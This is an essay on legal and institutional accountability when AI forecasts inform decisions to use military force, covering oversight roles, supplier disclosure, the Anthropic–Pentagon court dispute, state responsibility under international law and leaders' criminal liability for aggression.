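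Integrators also have little power over the people they serve. A minister can overrule them, and those who are outside contractors may lose their jobs for objecting. If the safe version of a tool is slow or awkward, a senior user may secretly go back to the public one. Müller and colleagues recommend treating integrators as holders of safety-critical posts, with better contracts, compulsory training and regular discussions with users. Better contracts would make it harder to dismiss integrators for objecting, but a minister could still ignore the objection, so integrators also need a way to warn the oversight body or the head of government directly.

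### Experts and a standing challenge

An integrator can report how often a tool has been wrong, but is unlikely to know whether a particular foreign general is bluffing. Davis therefore argues in Erskine's project report for "experts-in-the-loop". She would prohibit automating decisions on the use of force, and thinks it is not enough to put people with mainly technical skills in charge of the system. Because AI increases the amount of information and speeds up action, somebody has to know the subject well enough to interpret the output and think through the consequences. Her core decision-makers would include high-ranking officers and intelligence specialists. They would receive basic training in AI, and the government would keep training and assessing them in their own fields.

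The West Point cadets' results in the aircraft experiments give this some support. But experts can still forecast badly, as some did about Ukraine in 2022.

Davis's phrase "core decision makers" also needs care, because officers and intelligence specialists in a democracy advise elected leaders, and giving them part of the decision would take that part out of voters' control. Her argument does not require this. A government could require a named specialist to interpret each AI forecast before it reaches the head of government, which would bring in expertise and leave the decision with elected leaders.

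Intelligence services also need to train future specialists, but they have begun to give software some of the work through which junior analysts learn to judge evidence. Osonde Osoba, an AI researcher who contributed to the same project, regards the loss of some skills as a consequence of useful specialisation, which is reasonable for routine tasks. But if a service leaves every first draft to software, few of its senior staff may be able to recognise a bad draft in fifteen years.

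Experts can also agree with one another, and with a machine, too quickly. Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo recommends that Australia add a permanent "challenge function" to its net assessment work, which compares a country's strengths and weaknesses with those of possible adversaries. Staff in this role would question AI-supported intelligence and how analysts use the software. Heng wants them to do this routinely in quiet times, so questioning is already a habit when a crisis begins. He would also train analysts in "futures literacy", which involves imagining several possible futures.

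In the invented case, a challenge team could have received the reports of troop movements without the forecast and made the strongest argument that the neighbour was holding an exercise. It would have needed its own sources, since otherwise it might have relied on the same corrupted data as everyone else. It would also have to challenge forecasts of peace, because arguing only against war would be taking a side. If it objected to everything, though, it would soon lose its influence. A government could judge the team's value by recording how often its objections changed an assessment and how often they later proved correct.

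Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, reports that people who oversee AI are often unreliable because they lack competence or have harmful incentives. For example, an officer whose promotion depends on the chief of defence has an incentive not to embarrass the chief. At least some members of the challenge team should therefore have careers that do not depend on the people whose work they criticise.

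### Blame, delay and advisers without power

Each of these proposals gives a leader someone else to blame. An article in Slaw, a Canadian online legal magazine, reports that many organisations, when asked how they oversee AI, first answer "We have a committee." A head of government could say the same after a mistaken strike. The committee's approval would not reduce the leader's responsibility, but it might make the leader feel safer and satisfy part of the public.

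The best protection is to limit what the oversight body can approve. It could certify that a tool is fit for a particular use, such as detecting unusual troop movements, but never that an attack is justified. A leader could then cite the certificate to justify using the tool, but not to justify going to war. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* lists questions that an institution should be able to answer, including who could stop the system and who could investigate a failure, correct its source and answer to the person affected. The body should answer each of these questions by naming individuals rather than a committee.

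Delay is a more serious objection. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) observes that armed forces have had more coordination problems as they have come to depend on information systems, and every new reviewer adds another handover. In Erskine's project report, Osoba describes a hypothetical state whose inefficient procedures for reviewing AI slow its decisions on force and weaken deterrence. An adversary may be more willing to attack if it expects a slow response. Osoba still supports modest rules, because even a simple programme could encourage people to take accountability seriously.

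Much of the delay is avoidable. The oversight body can examine a tool months before a crisis, so that it only has to check the specific warning when one arrives. A state can also exempt from the checks its response to an attack that has clearly begun, which matters most for deterrence. The full checks would then apply mainly to a decision to strike first, where the law already requires a state to look for alternatives.

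The checks would still need a deadline. The Google proposal limits delays to ten days, which is too long when an attack is forecast within a week, so the deadline in a crisis would have to be set in hours. If the reviewers ran out of time, officials should treat the forecast as unverified rather than approved. If the attack is real, a delay of even a few hours might prevent a government from protecting its aircraft or its citizens, so defensive steps that do not involve force should not have to wait for the review.

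The people who check a system's output may be unfairly blamed for its failures. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The term compares this person, who shields the system from blame, to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the passengers. AIhub connects the idea with low-ranking staff who must correct a system's failures without the authority to change it. Commanders can also be in this position. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, they must answer for AI target recommendations that they "neither built nor reviewed", with ninety seconds to decide.

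An adviser on the oversight body would have more time than that, but might take the blame for a war that the body could not prevent. A power to suspend the tool would be a more suitable remedy than a veto over war, which would give unelected specialists control over national defence. An integrator or the oversight body could stop the forecast from going further up the chain if they found a serious fault. The head of government could overrule them, but only in writing, and would then have to answer for relying on a tool that its supervisors had rejected.

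Advisers without a veto still bear some blame if they know about a fault and keep quiet, because their duty to report it doesn't depend on having a veto.

### What suppliers must disclose

The company that supplies an AI system holds much of the information these people need. Sarah Logan of the Australian National University writes in Erskine's project report that intelligence agencies cannot easily check whether a supplier's training data is credible or has been tampered with. Suppliers have few commercial reasons to cooperate. Much of the text available online is in English, so a model trained on it may misjudge a country whose officials and newspapers use another language.

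In the same report, Deeks recommends using contracts to give defence departments a clear view of a system's data, its training and its limitations. A government has most influence before it signs, when the company still wants the sale. For a tool that forecasts attacks, the contract should require the supplier to disclose at least:

- what kinds of data it used, how recent they are and what is missing;
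- how the tool performed in tests, including its false alarms in earlier crises;
- which faults the company or its other customers have found;
- which tasks the model will refuse and which uses the licence forbids;
- whether the company can change the model or switch it off after delivery.

Disclosure has limits, because nobody can read all the text used to train a large language model, and Osoba doubts that technical explanations will settle who is accountable in any case. The largest developers publish long reports on safety tests of their new models, so Müller and colleagues go too far, at least for those developers, in saying that off-the-shelf models come with practically no documentation. But a general safety report does not show how well a model can predict an attack by a particular neighbour, so suppliers should also disclose what they have not tested.

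How much officials are to blame depends partly on what the supplier disclosed. If the company in the invented case warned that its tool often mistook exercises for attacks, officials who ignored the warning have little excuse. If the company hid the problem, it bears most of the blame for the false belief. If officials never asked and the company never volunteered the information, both failed.

A supplier's responsibility also depends on the limits it sets on use. If the licence forbids using a model to forecast attacks and an intelligence service does it anyway, the service has little basis for complaining that the forecast was poor. If the licence permits every lawful use, the government becomes responsible for deciding which uses are wise, but the supplier must still speak up if it knows that the model is unfit for one of them. A supplier that insisted on approving each use separately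 would come closer to taking part in the decision, and would bear more responsibility.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over such limits reached the American courts in 2026. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use the model for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose and would not let a private supplier dictate how. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), after negotiations failed, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk the same day. That label, historically reserved for foreign adversaries, required military contractors to cut their commercial ties with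 Anthropic.

Anthropic brought two lawsuits, with different results. Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the designation on 27 August. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. She also found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models deployed in national security systems. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

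On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority judged the company by its conduct, regardless of its good intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

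After the September ruling, the Pentagon could continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling did not extend to the rest of the federal government, and Lin's decision remained in effect. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Neither case was about who would be responsible for a mistaken war. The disputed limits also did not cover advice on whether to start one, although the limit on autonomous weapons might have affected some forms of automated self-defence. A government could have accepted both of Anthropic's conditions and still asked Claude whether a neighbouring country was about to attack.

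A government that claims the right to choose every lawful use of a model, as the Pentagon does, cannot later blame the supplier for the use it chose, though it can still blame the supplier for hiding a fault.

The judges' disagreement also bears on the duty to disclose. Officials can plan around a model's refusals if the supplier discloses them in advance, but if they first discover a refusal during a crisis, they may lose a source of warning when they most need it. Henderson's distinction between honest and hidden restrictions is therefore the right one for deciding whether the supplier behaved badly. The majority's concern still matters in practice, because a leader loses the model's help even when it refuses for admirable reasons.

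A tool may also be hard to abandon quickly. The United States attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's designation, and American forces reportedly used Claude in the campaign. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that national security increasingly depends on the ethical standards and business decisions of technology companies. It notes that the US Army has appointed senior executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir to a new unit, Detachment 201. An executive who is also an army officer may owe the military frank advice about their own company's product. Governments should keep those two roles apart for any tool that informs decisions on force, and should know before a crisis how they would manage without it.

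### Who must know, do and sign what

The table applies these duties to the invented case. The supplier, the integrator and the oversight body would do most of their work before the crisis, and the others would have to finish theirs within the week. The legislature has no row because its role depends on the constitution.

A signature records what a person has checked, and should cover only what they could know and control. It does not make the signer guilty if the war turns out to be a mistake. Anyone who cannot honestly sign should explain why in writing, and the head of government should receive the explanation with the forecast.

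| Role | Must know | Must do | Must sign before force is ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The model's faults, refusals and untested uses | Disclose them, and give notice before changing the model | A statement that the disclosure is complete and up to date |
| Integrator | How the tool performed in past crises, and what has changed since | Check that it is working normally, and suspend it if it is not | The test record, with a list of uses for which the tool is unfit |
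| Oversight body | The test results, and its members' conflicts of interest | Approve or refuse each use, and brief leaders on the tool's limits | A certificate for the tool, with members' names and any dissent |
| Intelligence analyst | What evidence produced the warning, and which other sources share it | Make a separate assessment before seeing the forecast | The assessment, including other explanations for the troop movements |
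| Challenge team | The same evidence, and some from sources of its own | Make the best case that no attack is coming | A written challenge that nobody else may shorten |
| Chief of defence | How far each military option depends on the forecast | Propose defensive steps as well as a strike | Military advice that covers what happens if the forecast is wrong |
| Legal adviser | The facts behind the claim of self-defence, and the doubts about them | Assess each option against the law | A legal opinion that states which facts it assumes |
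| Minister of defence | Who has signed, who has refused and why | Resolve contradictions between the advisers, or report them | The proposal, with every objection attached |
| Head of government | How likely the warning is to be false, and what alternatives remain | Question the advisers, try to contact the neighbour, and decide | The order, with the leader's own reasons for it |

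## The state's legal responsibility when an AI error leads to force

Other countries can hold the state as a whole responsible, however its government divides duties among its officials. The neighbour in the invented case has to show that the state broke international law, but it doesn't have to work out whether the integrator or the minister made the mistake.

The general rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts. No treaty contains its articles, but lawyers generally accept that they reflect customary law. They lead to four steps:

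1. The conduct must be attributable to the state, which means that the law treats it as the state's own.
2. It must breach an international obligation that binds the state.
3. No recognised circumstance, such as valid self-defence, may preclude its wrongfulness.
4. If the conduct was wrongful, the state must make full reparation for the injury it caused.

There is little doubt that what officials do on AI advice is attributable to the state. The International Law Commission starts from the idea that a state can act only through people, and the acts of its government and armed forces count as its own even when those bodies exceed their authority. In the invented case, the head of government ordered the strike and the armed forces carried it out, so the strike is attributable to the state even though a private company's software produced the forecast. International law treats the state as a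 single legal person, though domestic law may treat each ministry as a separate one. A government also cannot defend itself by showing that its constitution allowed the strike.

A state can also be responsible for failing to act. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, about mines in its waters and did not warn other states. A government that knew its automated defences were faulty and left them running would face a similar argument.

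Breach is harder to establish when the state made an honest mistake. The Commission sets no general rule on whether a state must be at fault, because that depends on the obligation. Genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a group. If an obligation has no mental element, only the state's act matters. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bans force, does not mention intention, negligence or mistakes, so lawyers have to infer whether a breach requires fault.

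### Three ways for an AI system to go wrong

Ashley Deeks has used three scenarios to try to work out a state's legal responsibility when an AI error leads to force. All three involve armed underwater vehicles that can fire in self-defence without a further human order.

The first system is flawed. State A tests its vehicles in the usual way and sends them to sea. Two of State B's warships then pass peacefully through State A's coastal waters, and the vehicles mistake the ships for attackers and sink them. The cause could be poor training data, weak tests, a system that reacts too readily, or something the developers never identify.

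In another scenario, an adversary, State B, corrupts State A's training data or later hacks its vehicles, so that the vehicles detect threats that do not exist. They misidentify State C's cruise ship, with 1,000 passengers aboard, as a warship about to attack, and fire missiles at the ship and at a naval operations centre in C's territory.

In the last scenario, two competing systems meet. A's vehicles approach B's and use sonar to study them, and B's vehicles jam the sonar. A has trained its vehicles to treat jamming as hostile, so they fire warning shots. B's vehicles treat the shots as an attack and sink A's vehicles. Neither government had expected its vehicles to meet another country's unmanned craft.

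### How careful a state must be

The standard of care is the effort a state must make to get its facts right. Under strict liability, a state that defended itself against an attack that was not happening would break the law however careful it had been. The words "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51 are consistent with strict liability.

Deeks tentatively concludes that the standard is lower and requires good faith and objective reasonableness. The state must honestly believe that the facts justify force, and a reasonable state with the same information must be able to reach the same belief. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential guide by legal experts to the law on cyber operations, contains a similar test, which is based on what the state knew at the time, not on what emerged later.

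Deeks would place the burden of proof on the state that used force. To show that it had been reasonable, that state would need to have

- trained the system on enough data of good quality;
- tested it during development and again in realistic conditions;
- made sure that it would use only necessary and proportionate force;
- reviewed whether the weapon could comply with the laws of war;
- demanded very high confidence in its performance before deploying it;
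- asked friendly hackers to try to break into it;
- set it against a rival system run by its own staff or an ally.

She recognises that governments may think the last three go beyond what is reasonable. If they do, she proposes that they adopt a stricter standard, "abundance of caution", which includes all three. Her reasons are the harm a mistaken war would do, how easily an enemy can corrupt these systems, and how unpredictably rival systems may interact.

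Whether State A broke the law by sinking B's warships depends on the standard applied. A may have broken no law if it prepared its vehicles reasonably, but it would probably fail the stricter standard because thorough tests should have exposed the fault. If B poisons A's system, A is probably responsible if it should have prevented the corruption and its tests should have revealed it. A has a better defence if B broke through good security after the tests. B may be responsible for the attack on C if it could foresee that the vehicles would fire. Deeks thinks both governments acted unreasonably in the scenario with competing systems. Such an encounter might have counted as a freak event in 2015, but so many states now use underwater vehicles that governments should expect one.

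Few scholars have written about the standard of care for mistaken self-defence, and Deeks found no earlier work on how it applies to AI. Her list is therefore better evidence of what a careful government should do than of what the law already requires.

### Whether the ban on force depends on intention

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, asks whether a state can break the ban without intending to use force. Most specialists think it cannot, although they disagree about what it must intend. On the narrowest view, a state breaks the ban only if it hits the target it meant to hit. The more common view requires hostile intent towards the country that suffers the harm, so a missile meant for one state that lands in another would not breach the ban. On the broadest view, the state need only have meant to use force against somebody.

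Buchan rejects all three views and says the victim need not prove negligence either. His main evidence is a series of recent government statements on cyber operations, none of which requires intention or negligence. Australia and New Zealand, for instance, count effects that were "intended or reasonably expected". He also argues that requiring fault would leave a gap in responsibility whenever an AI system attacked something nobody had chosen, and that victims can rarely prove what another government intended.

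Causation limits the state's responsibility. The force must be something the state's conduct was necessary to bring about, and a reasonable state in the same position must have been able to foresee it. Suppose a surveillance drone crashes into a foreign village during a storm. The state that launched it is responsible if forecasters had predicted the storm, but not if the weather was too unusual to foresee. A state that deploys an AI system without adequate tests can't predict what the system will do, so Buchan treats almost anything that follows as foreseeable. A hacker's interference relieves the state of responsibility only if the interference was also unforeseeable, for instance because the system was secure and the attack was unprecedented.

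Evidence from real mistakes is less clear. In 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of an outdated map. The CIA had reviewed the map in 1997 and 1998 without noticing that the embassy had moved in 1996. Buchan stresses that China, in the Security Council debate on the bombing, called it a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not". The manual edited by Graham cites the same debate but adopts the opposite rule, that force resulting from human error or a technical malfunction falls outside the ban. The Netherlands had argued in the debate that an accident was not an attack on China's integrity.

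China did not specifically accuse the United States of breaching the ban on force, so its protest does little to settle the matter. The cyber statements are also weaker evidence than Buchan suggests, because a government can leave intention out of a general statement about computer networks without having decided how the law should treat a missile strike on the wrong country.

### Where Deeks and Buchan agree

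Deeks and Buchan start from different questions, but often reach the same result. The table applies their reasoning to four situations.

| Situation | Deeks | Buchan |
|---|---|---|
| A poorly tested system uses force by mistake | The state is responsible because it was unreasonable | The state is responsible because the harm was foreseeable |
| An unprecedented hack defeats good security | The state may have a defence | The state is not responsible |
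| A state takes every reasonable precaution, but the harm is still foreseeable | The state may have broken no law | The state is responsible |
| A leader orders a strike because of a false forecast | The strike may be lawful if the mistake was honest and reasonable | The strike breaches the ban unless self-defence justifies it |

Buchan's and Deeks's approaches conflict when a state has taken precautions. Buchan's example resembles Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear facility. A state secretly puts AI software into a foreign nuclear plant and does its best to confine it there, but a technician accidentally releases it and it causes damage in other countries. Buchan holds the state responsible because it could foresee that a virus might escape. Under Deeks's approach, the state's precautions could show that it had met its obligation.

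Buchan's argument concerns the ban on force, not the exception for self-defence, so it does not settle whether a state that believed a false forecast can claim self-defence. *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, part of the International cyber law: interactive toolkit, an online guide hosted by a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, states that a mistake of fact is not on the Commission's list of circumstances that preclude wrongfulness. It adds that such a mistake cannot support any circumstance that is on the list, including self-defence, so a state that retaliates against the wrong country acts at its own risk.

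The International cyber law: interactive toolkit is right about the list, but this does not fully answer Deeks. She treats reasonableness as part of the rule on self-defence, so a state that made a reasonable mistake would not have breached its obligation. The Commission leaves room for that argument because it accepts that whether fault matters depends on the obligation.

### The airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down

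The *Vincennes* case of 1988 is a useful test because governments put their legal arguments on record. The crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Buchan traces the error to the ship's air-defence system, whereas Kahn and colleagues trace it to the crew. The error is legally attributable to the United States in either case, because both the crew and the system belonged to the US Navy.

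The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible if it had been mistaken about an attack. At least seven other states seemed to agree, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan. When Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, it denied that there had been a mistake. It added that any mistake would have been grossly negligent and would not have made the shooting "any less unlawful".

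Under Deeks's standard, the result depends on what the crew could reasonably have believed in the few minutes they had. If the combat system had correctly identified the plane, that counts heavily against them. Buchan's test leads more directly to a breach, since the crew fired on purpose and could foresee the result. The common requirement of hostile intent would not help the United States either, because the crew meant to fire at an Iranian aircraft. Its only defence would be self-defence, which again raises the question of mistake.

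The Court never answered that question. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal responsibility.

Marko Milanovic, who has written extensively on mistaken uses of force, thinks the law might excuse a mistake that is honest and objectively reasonable. He would limit the excuse to immediate defensive reactions when there is no time to deliberate, as in the conditions Daniel Webster described after the destruction of the *Caroline*. It might cover a ship's captain with minutes to act, but it would not cover a cabinet with a week to decide.

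### When a leader acts on the forecast

Deeks presumes that her standard would also apply if a state used a decision-support system to initiate force. But a human makes the decision in that case, which weakens several defences the state could raise if a machine had fired by itself.

Intention and causation are no longer in dispute, because the head of government in the invented case meant to strike the neighbour and the armed forces hit what they aimed at. The strike satisfies even the narrowest requirement of intention. It also falls outside the rule on human error in the manual edited by Graham, because the error concerned the reason for the strike, not whether to use force.

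A state also cannot rely on force majeure when its leader orders force on AI advice. Force majeure excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply with its obligations, but the leader could have refused to give the order. A government could at least try the argument if a hacker had taken over its vehicles.

To show care, the state must also have tested the tool properly before relying on it, and its officials must have questioned the particular warning during the crisis. Some of Deeks's steps are easy to apply to a forecasting tool. The government can test it on past crises and have its own staff feed it forged evidence. However, a legal review designed for weapons would not show whether the tool can tell an exercise from an attack. Asking about false alarms and contacting the neighbour during the crisis would be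 better evidence of reasonable care than any certificate.

A state may know more than its leader does. Suppose the integrator knew that the tool had failed in earlier crises, but the warning never reached the head of government. The leader might personally deserve little blame. But because international law treats the state as a single entity, the neighbour could argue that the state knew about the fault and acted unreasonably. A government therefore gains little legal protection by keeping its leader ignorant.

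A mistake about the law is different from a mistake about the facts. If the law forbids a strike against an attack that is still days away, the strike would be unlawful even if the forecast were accurate, so Deeks's standard cannot excuse a strike based on an inaccurate forecast. Before relying on that standard, the government would have to defend its view of anticipatory self-defence, which many states would reject.

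The state loses under either approach in the case of the careless leader, who asked no questions. The careful leader's checks might give the state a good defence under Deeks's standard, although a court would ask why nobody noticed that the analysts and the model relied on the same corrupted data. Milanovic's narrower exception would not apply, because the government had six days to deliberate.

The International Court of Justice's *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003) gives some support to the stricter view. On 16 October 1987, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms three days later. The Court required the United States to prove that Iran was responsible for an armed attack, and found the evidence insufficient. It did not consider whether American officials had reasonably believed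 that Iran was responsible. *Oil Platforms* resembles the invented case more than the *Vincennes* incident does, because a government had days to assess disputed intelligence. But it involved a failure of proof rather than an admitted mistake, so it doesn't rule out Deeks's standard.

Another reason to be cautious about excusing mistakes is that if a reasonable mistake made a first strike lawful, both countries could be lawfully fighting in self-defence against each other. In the manual edited by Graham, only a deliberate use of force can be an armed attack. If a missile launches itself because of a malfunction, the victim may not respond in self-defence, though the state that owns the missile may be responsible under other rules. A strike that a leader orders is deliberate, even if the leader was mistaken, so the country it hits may defend itself.

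The simplest way to avoid that result is to treat the strike as unlawful even if the leader was careful. That seems fair when a government has had days to decide, because the neighbour did nothing wrong and the government that chose to rely on the forecast is better placed to bear the losses if it is wrong. Deeks's standard is easier to defend when a state must respond immediately and could lose its ships or cities by waiting for certainty.

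A compromise would excuse a state that had been careful but still require it to compensate the neighbour for deaths and damaged buildings. The neighbour would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. Deeks notes that a state may owe compensation even if it can show that its error was reasonable, though lawyers dispute this.

If another government had planted evidence of an attack, it might share responsibility. *Scenario 21* of the International cyber law: interactive toolkit describes a similar deception, in which a state disguises a cyber operation so that its victim blames and retaliates against an innocent country. Under Buchan's test, the deceiver would be a legal cause of the strike if it could foresee that its forgery would lead to it. The government that believed the forgery would not automatically escape responsibility, because it still chose to use force. The neighbour could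 claim against both governments, but could not recover more than it had lost.

### Reports to the Security Council

After attacking the Iranian platforms in 1987 and 1988, the United States sent the Security Council the reports that Article 51 requires. The Court could therefore compare an early version of the American case with the evidence. In 1987, the United States had cited a series of Iranian attacks as well as the missile that hit the tanker. The Court found that even taken together, and leaving aside who was responsible for them, these incidents did not seem to amount to an armed attack on the United States.

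A report is a much weaker check at the time of the attack. The state has already used force, and any permanent member can block the Council from taking action against it. Article 51 also does not specify what evidence the report must contain. The government in the invented case could write that it had "reliable intelligence" of an imminent attack without mentioning that the intelligence came from a model. Reports would be more useful if states said whether an AI forecast supported the claim, what other evidence confirmed it and how they had checked it. They could do this without publishing technical details that might help an enemy deceive the system.

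### Courts and reparations

Few victim states will get a hearing, because the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction in some form. Iran relied on a 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce with the United States, which neither government had mentioned at the time of the attacks. It brought the case in 1992, and the Court gave judgment in 2003, sixteen years after the first attack. The United States has since withdrawn from the treaty.

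The Court could rule only on breaches of the treaty, and Iran's claim concerned the treaty's guarantee of free commerce between the two countries. The Court found that the attacks were not justified as self-defence but had not infringed that freedom, so Iran received no compensation.

States sometimes have to pay for using force unlawfully. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for an invasion it had ruled unlawful in 2005. But reparations that may come due several elections later are unlikely to deter a government deciding whether to strike this week.

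AI would make the evidence harder to obtain, because the neighbour cannot inspect the model, its training data or the warning the leader received. Deeks's rule on the burden of proof would help, because a state that refused to disclose this evidence could not show that it had acted reasonably. Such a state might still prefer losing the argument to revealing how its warning system works. It could also do what the United States did in 1996 and pay without admitting responsibility, which compensates families but leaves the law uncertain.

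### How other states respond

Other governments can act much sooner than a court. The ban on force is an obligation owed to every state, so countries that suffered no damage may also condemn a breach. The neighbour can demand reparation and take countermeasures. These are normally unlawful steps, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that the law allows in response to a wrong, provided they do not involve force.

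A victim state's most dangerous response to a mistaken attack is a counter-attack. Deeks hopes that if states agreed in advance on how the law treats AI errors, victims would react more predictably and fewer accidents would grow into wars. She advises a state whose system has fired by mistake to contact the victim at once and, if necessary, share forensic evidence of what went wrong. She would also expect the state to deactivate the system and thoroughly retest it.

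The same advice applies to a government that discovers its forecast was false. An early admission would weaken its legal defence and might be politically ruinous for the leader who ordered the strike. But if the government stopped its attacks and showed the neighbour how the mistake had happened, the neighbour would have much less reason to think it needed force to prevent another strike. The neighbour would have to assume that the next warning could lead to another attack if the government insisted that the forecast had been right.

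## Leaders' criminal responsibility for aggression

A state pays reparations out of public money, so the head of government who ordered the strike may pay nothing. A criminal court can punish that person directly. The crime of aggression concerns the decision to use force, whereas war crimes concern how people fight. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals rather than states, has been able to hear aggression cases since 17 July 2018 but has not yet tried one.

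The definition is in Article 8 bis of the ICC's *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, which member states added at a conference in Kampala in 2010. A prosecutor must prove that:

1. a state committed an act of aggression, meaning that it used armed force against another state in breach of the UN Charter;
2. the act was a "manifest" violation of the Charter by its character, gravity and scale;
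3. the accused was in a position "effectively to exercise control over or to direct" the state's political or military action;
4. the accused planned, prepared, initiated or executed the act;
5. the accused acted with intent and knowledge.

### Whether the strike was a manifest violation

The Statute lists bombarding another state's territory as an act of aggression, whether or not anyone has declared war. Lawful self-defence is not aggression, but the neighbour in the invented case had planned no attack.

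The word "manifest" excludes many unlawful uses of force. According to a handbook accompanying a letter from Fernández de Gurmendi (2023), then president of the Court's assembly of member states, the crime covers only very serious and unambiguously illegal cases. The states also agreed in Kampala that character, gravity or scale alone is not enough. One missile fired at an empty radar station would probably not qualify, even if it was clearly illegal. A week of bombing that killed thousands of people would be grave and large enough, so the dispute would be about its character.

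The neighbour was not about to attack, and no government claims a right to bomb a country that threatens nobody, so the violation was plain. If an attack really had been imminent, a court could hardly call the strike manifestly illegal, because some governments would have considered it lawful and the Statute requires judges to resolve any ambiguity in the definition of a crime in favour of the accused. The Court's Elements of Crimes, which a report by the ICC Assembly of States Parties describes as an aid to interpreting the definitions, treat "manifest" as an objective question. Defence lawyers would want the judges to consider only what the government knew at the time, but that knowledge fits better under the mental element.

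### Where the leadership limit comes from

After the Second World War, the Nuremberg Tribunal convicted twelve leading Germans of crimes against peace, the older name for aggression. American judges at later trials in the same city then had to decide how far down the hierarchy this responsibility went.

In the High Command case of 1948, the accused were field marshals, generals and an admiral. The judges looked for where criminal responsibility for aggressive war began, between the dictator and the common soldier. They held that it depended on an officer's power "to shape or influence" the policy of going to war, rather than on rank. An officer who knew that a war was aggressive, but only carried out a policy that others had made, was not guilty of crimes against peace. The judges acquitted all the officers of that charge but convicted most of them of other crimes.

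Article 8 bis seems stricter, because someone can influence a policy without controlling or directing it. The difference matters most for advisers. More than one person can meet the test, and the word "effectively" suggests that judges should look at actual power rather than job titles.

### Who falls inside the limit

The head of government is clearly inside. They had the power to decide, and initiated the act by ordering it.

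The chief of defence probably falls within the limit too, because the definition mentions military as well as political action and the chief directs the armed forces. The High Command case might protect a chief who only carried out the cabinet's policy, but this chief helped make that policy by recommending striking first. The Nuremberg Tribunal convicted Wilhelm Keitel, head of the German armed forces' high command, of crimes against peace, and did not accept superior orders as an excuse. The Rome Statute allows that excuse only if the order was not manifestly unlawful, so it is of little use against a charge of aggression, which already requires a manifest violation. A chief who had argued against the strike and then obeyed would have a better claim to be outside the limit, though the words "military action" might still cover them.

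An intelligence chief who personally approved the forecast would normally fall outside Article 8 bis, because they inform a decision that others make. The older Nuremberg wording might have covered them. Article 8 bis could also cover them if they sat in the war cabinet, controlled which evidence ministers saw and usually got the decision they wanted.

The leadership limit can protect a dishonest adviser. Suppose the intelligence chief knows the forecast is false but hides this to start a war, and the head of government believes the forecast and orders the strike. The ICC can normally convict someone who commits a crime through another person, even if that person is innocent. For aggression, however, Article 25(3 bis) applies this limit to every form of participation, including helping. If the intelligence chief had no effective control over policy, the Court could convict neither the chief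 nor the head of government. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who tricks a government into war has directed its action, but the rule on ambiguity would favour the defence.

An integrator who installs and tests the software falls outside the crime of aggression, even if they knew that the tool was faulty. Their work may contribute to an attack, but it gives them no control over whether the state goes to war. The law is different for other international crimes. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes* (2026) describes an intelligence officer who oversees a surveillance system, knows that it is biased, and sees the government use it to detain members of an ethnic or religious group. That officer could be charged as an accessory despite having no power over government policy.

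If the integrator works for a private contractor, most lawyers would exclude them for that reason as well. Hajdin argues against this view in *Responsibility of Private Individuals for Complicity in a War of Aggression*. Calderon-Meza recalls in *Non-State Accessories Will Not Be Immune from Prosecution for Aggression* that prosecutors at Nuremberg charged executives of the Krupp arms company with crimes against peace. The judges acquitted them of those charges, so the case is weak support for Hajdin's position. Even if Hajdin is right, this would matter more for a company head with real power over a government than for an integrator. An integrator who falsified test results could still face charges under national law.

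### What the leader must have known

Article 30 of the Statute requires intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. They know of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists. *The Actus Reus of the Crime of Aggression* (2023) treats the violence as a consequence and its status as an act of aggression as a circumstance.

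The head of government meant to cause the violence, so the dispute would be about whether they knew the facts that made it a manifest violation of the UN Charter. A prosecutor does not have to show that the leader had assessed whether it was legal.

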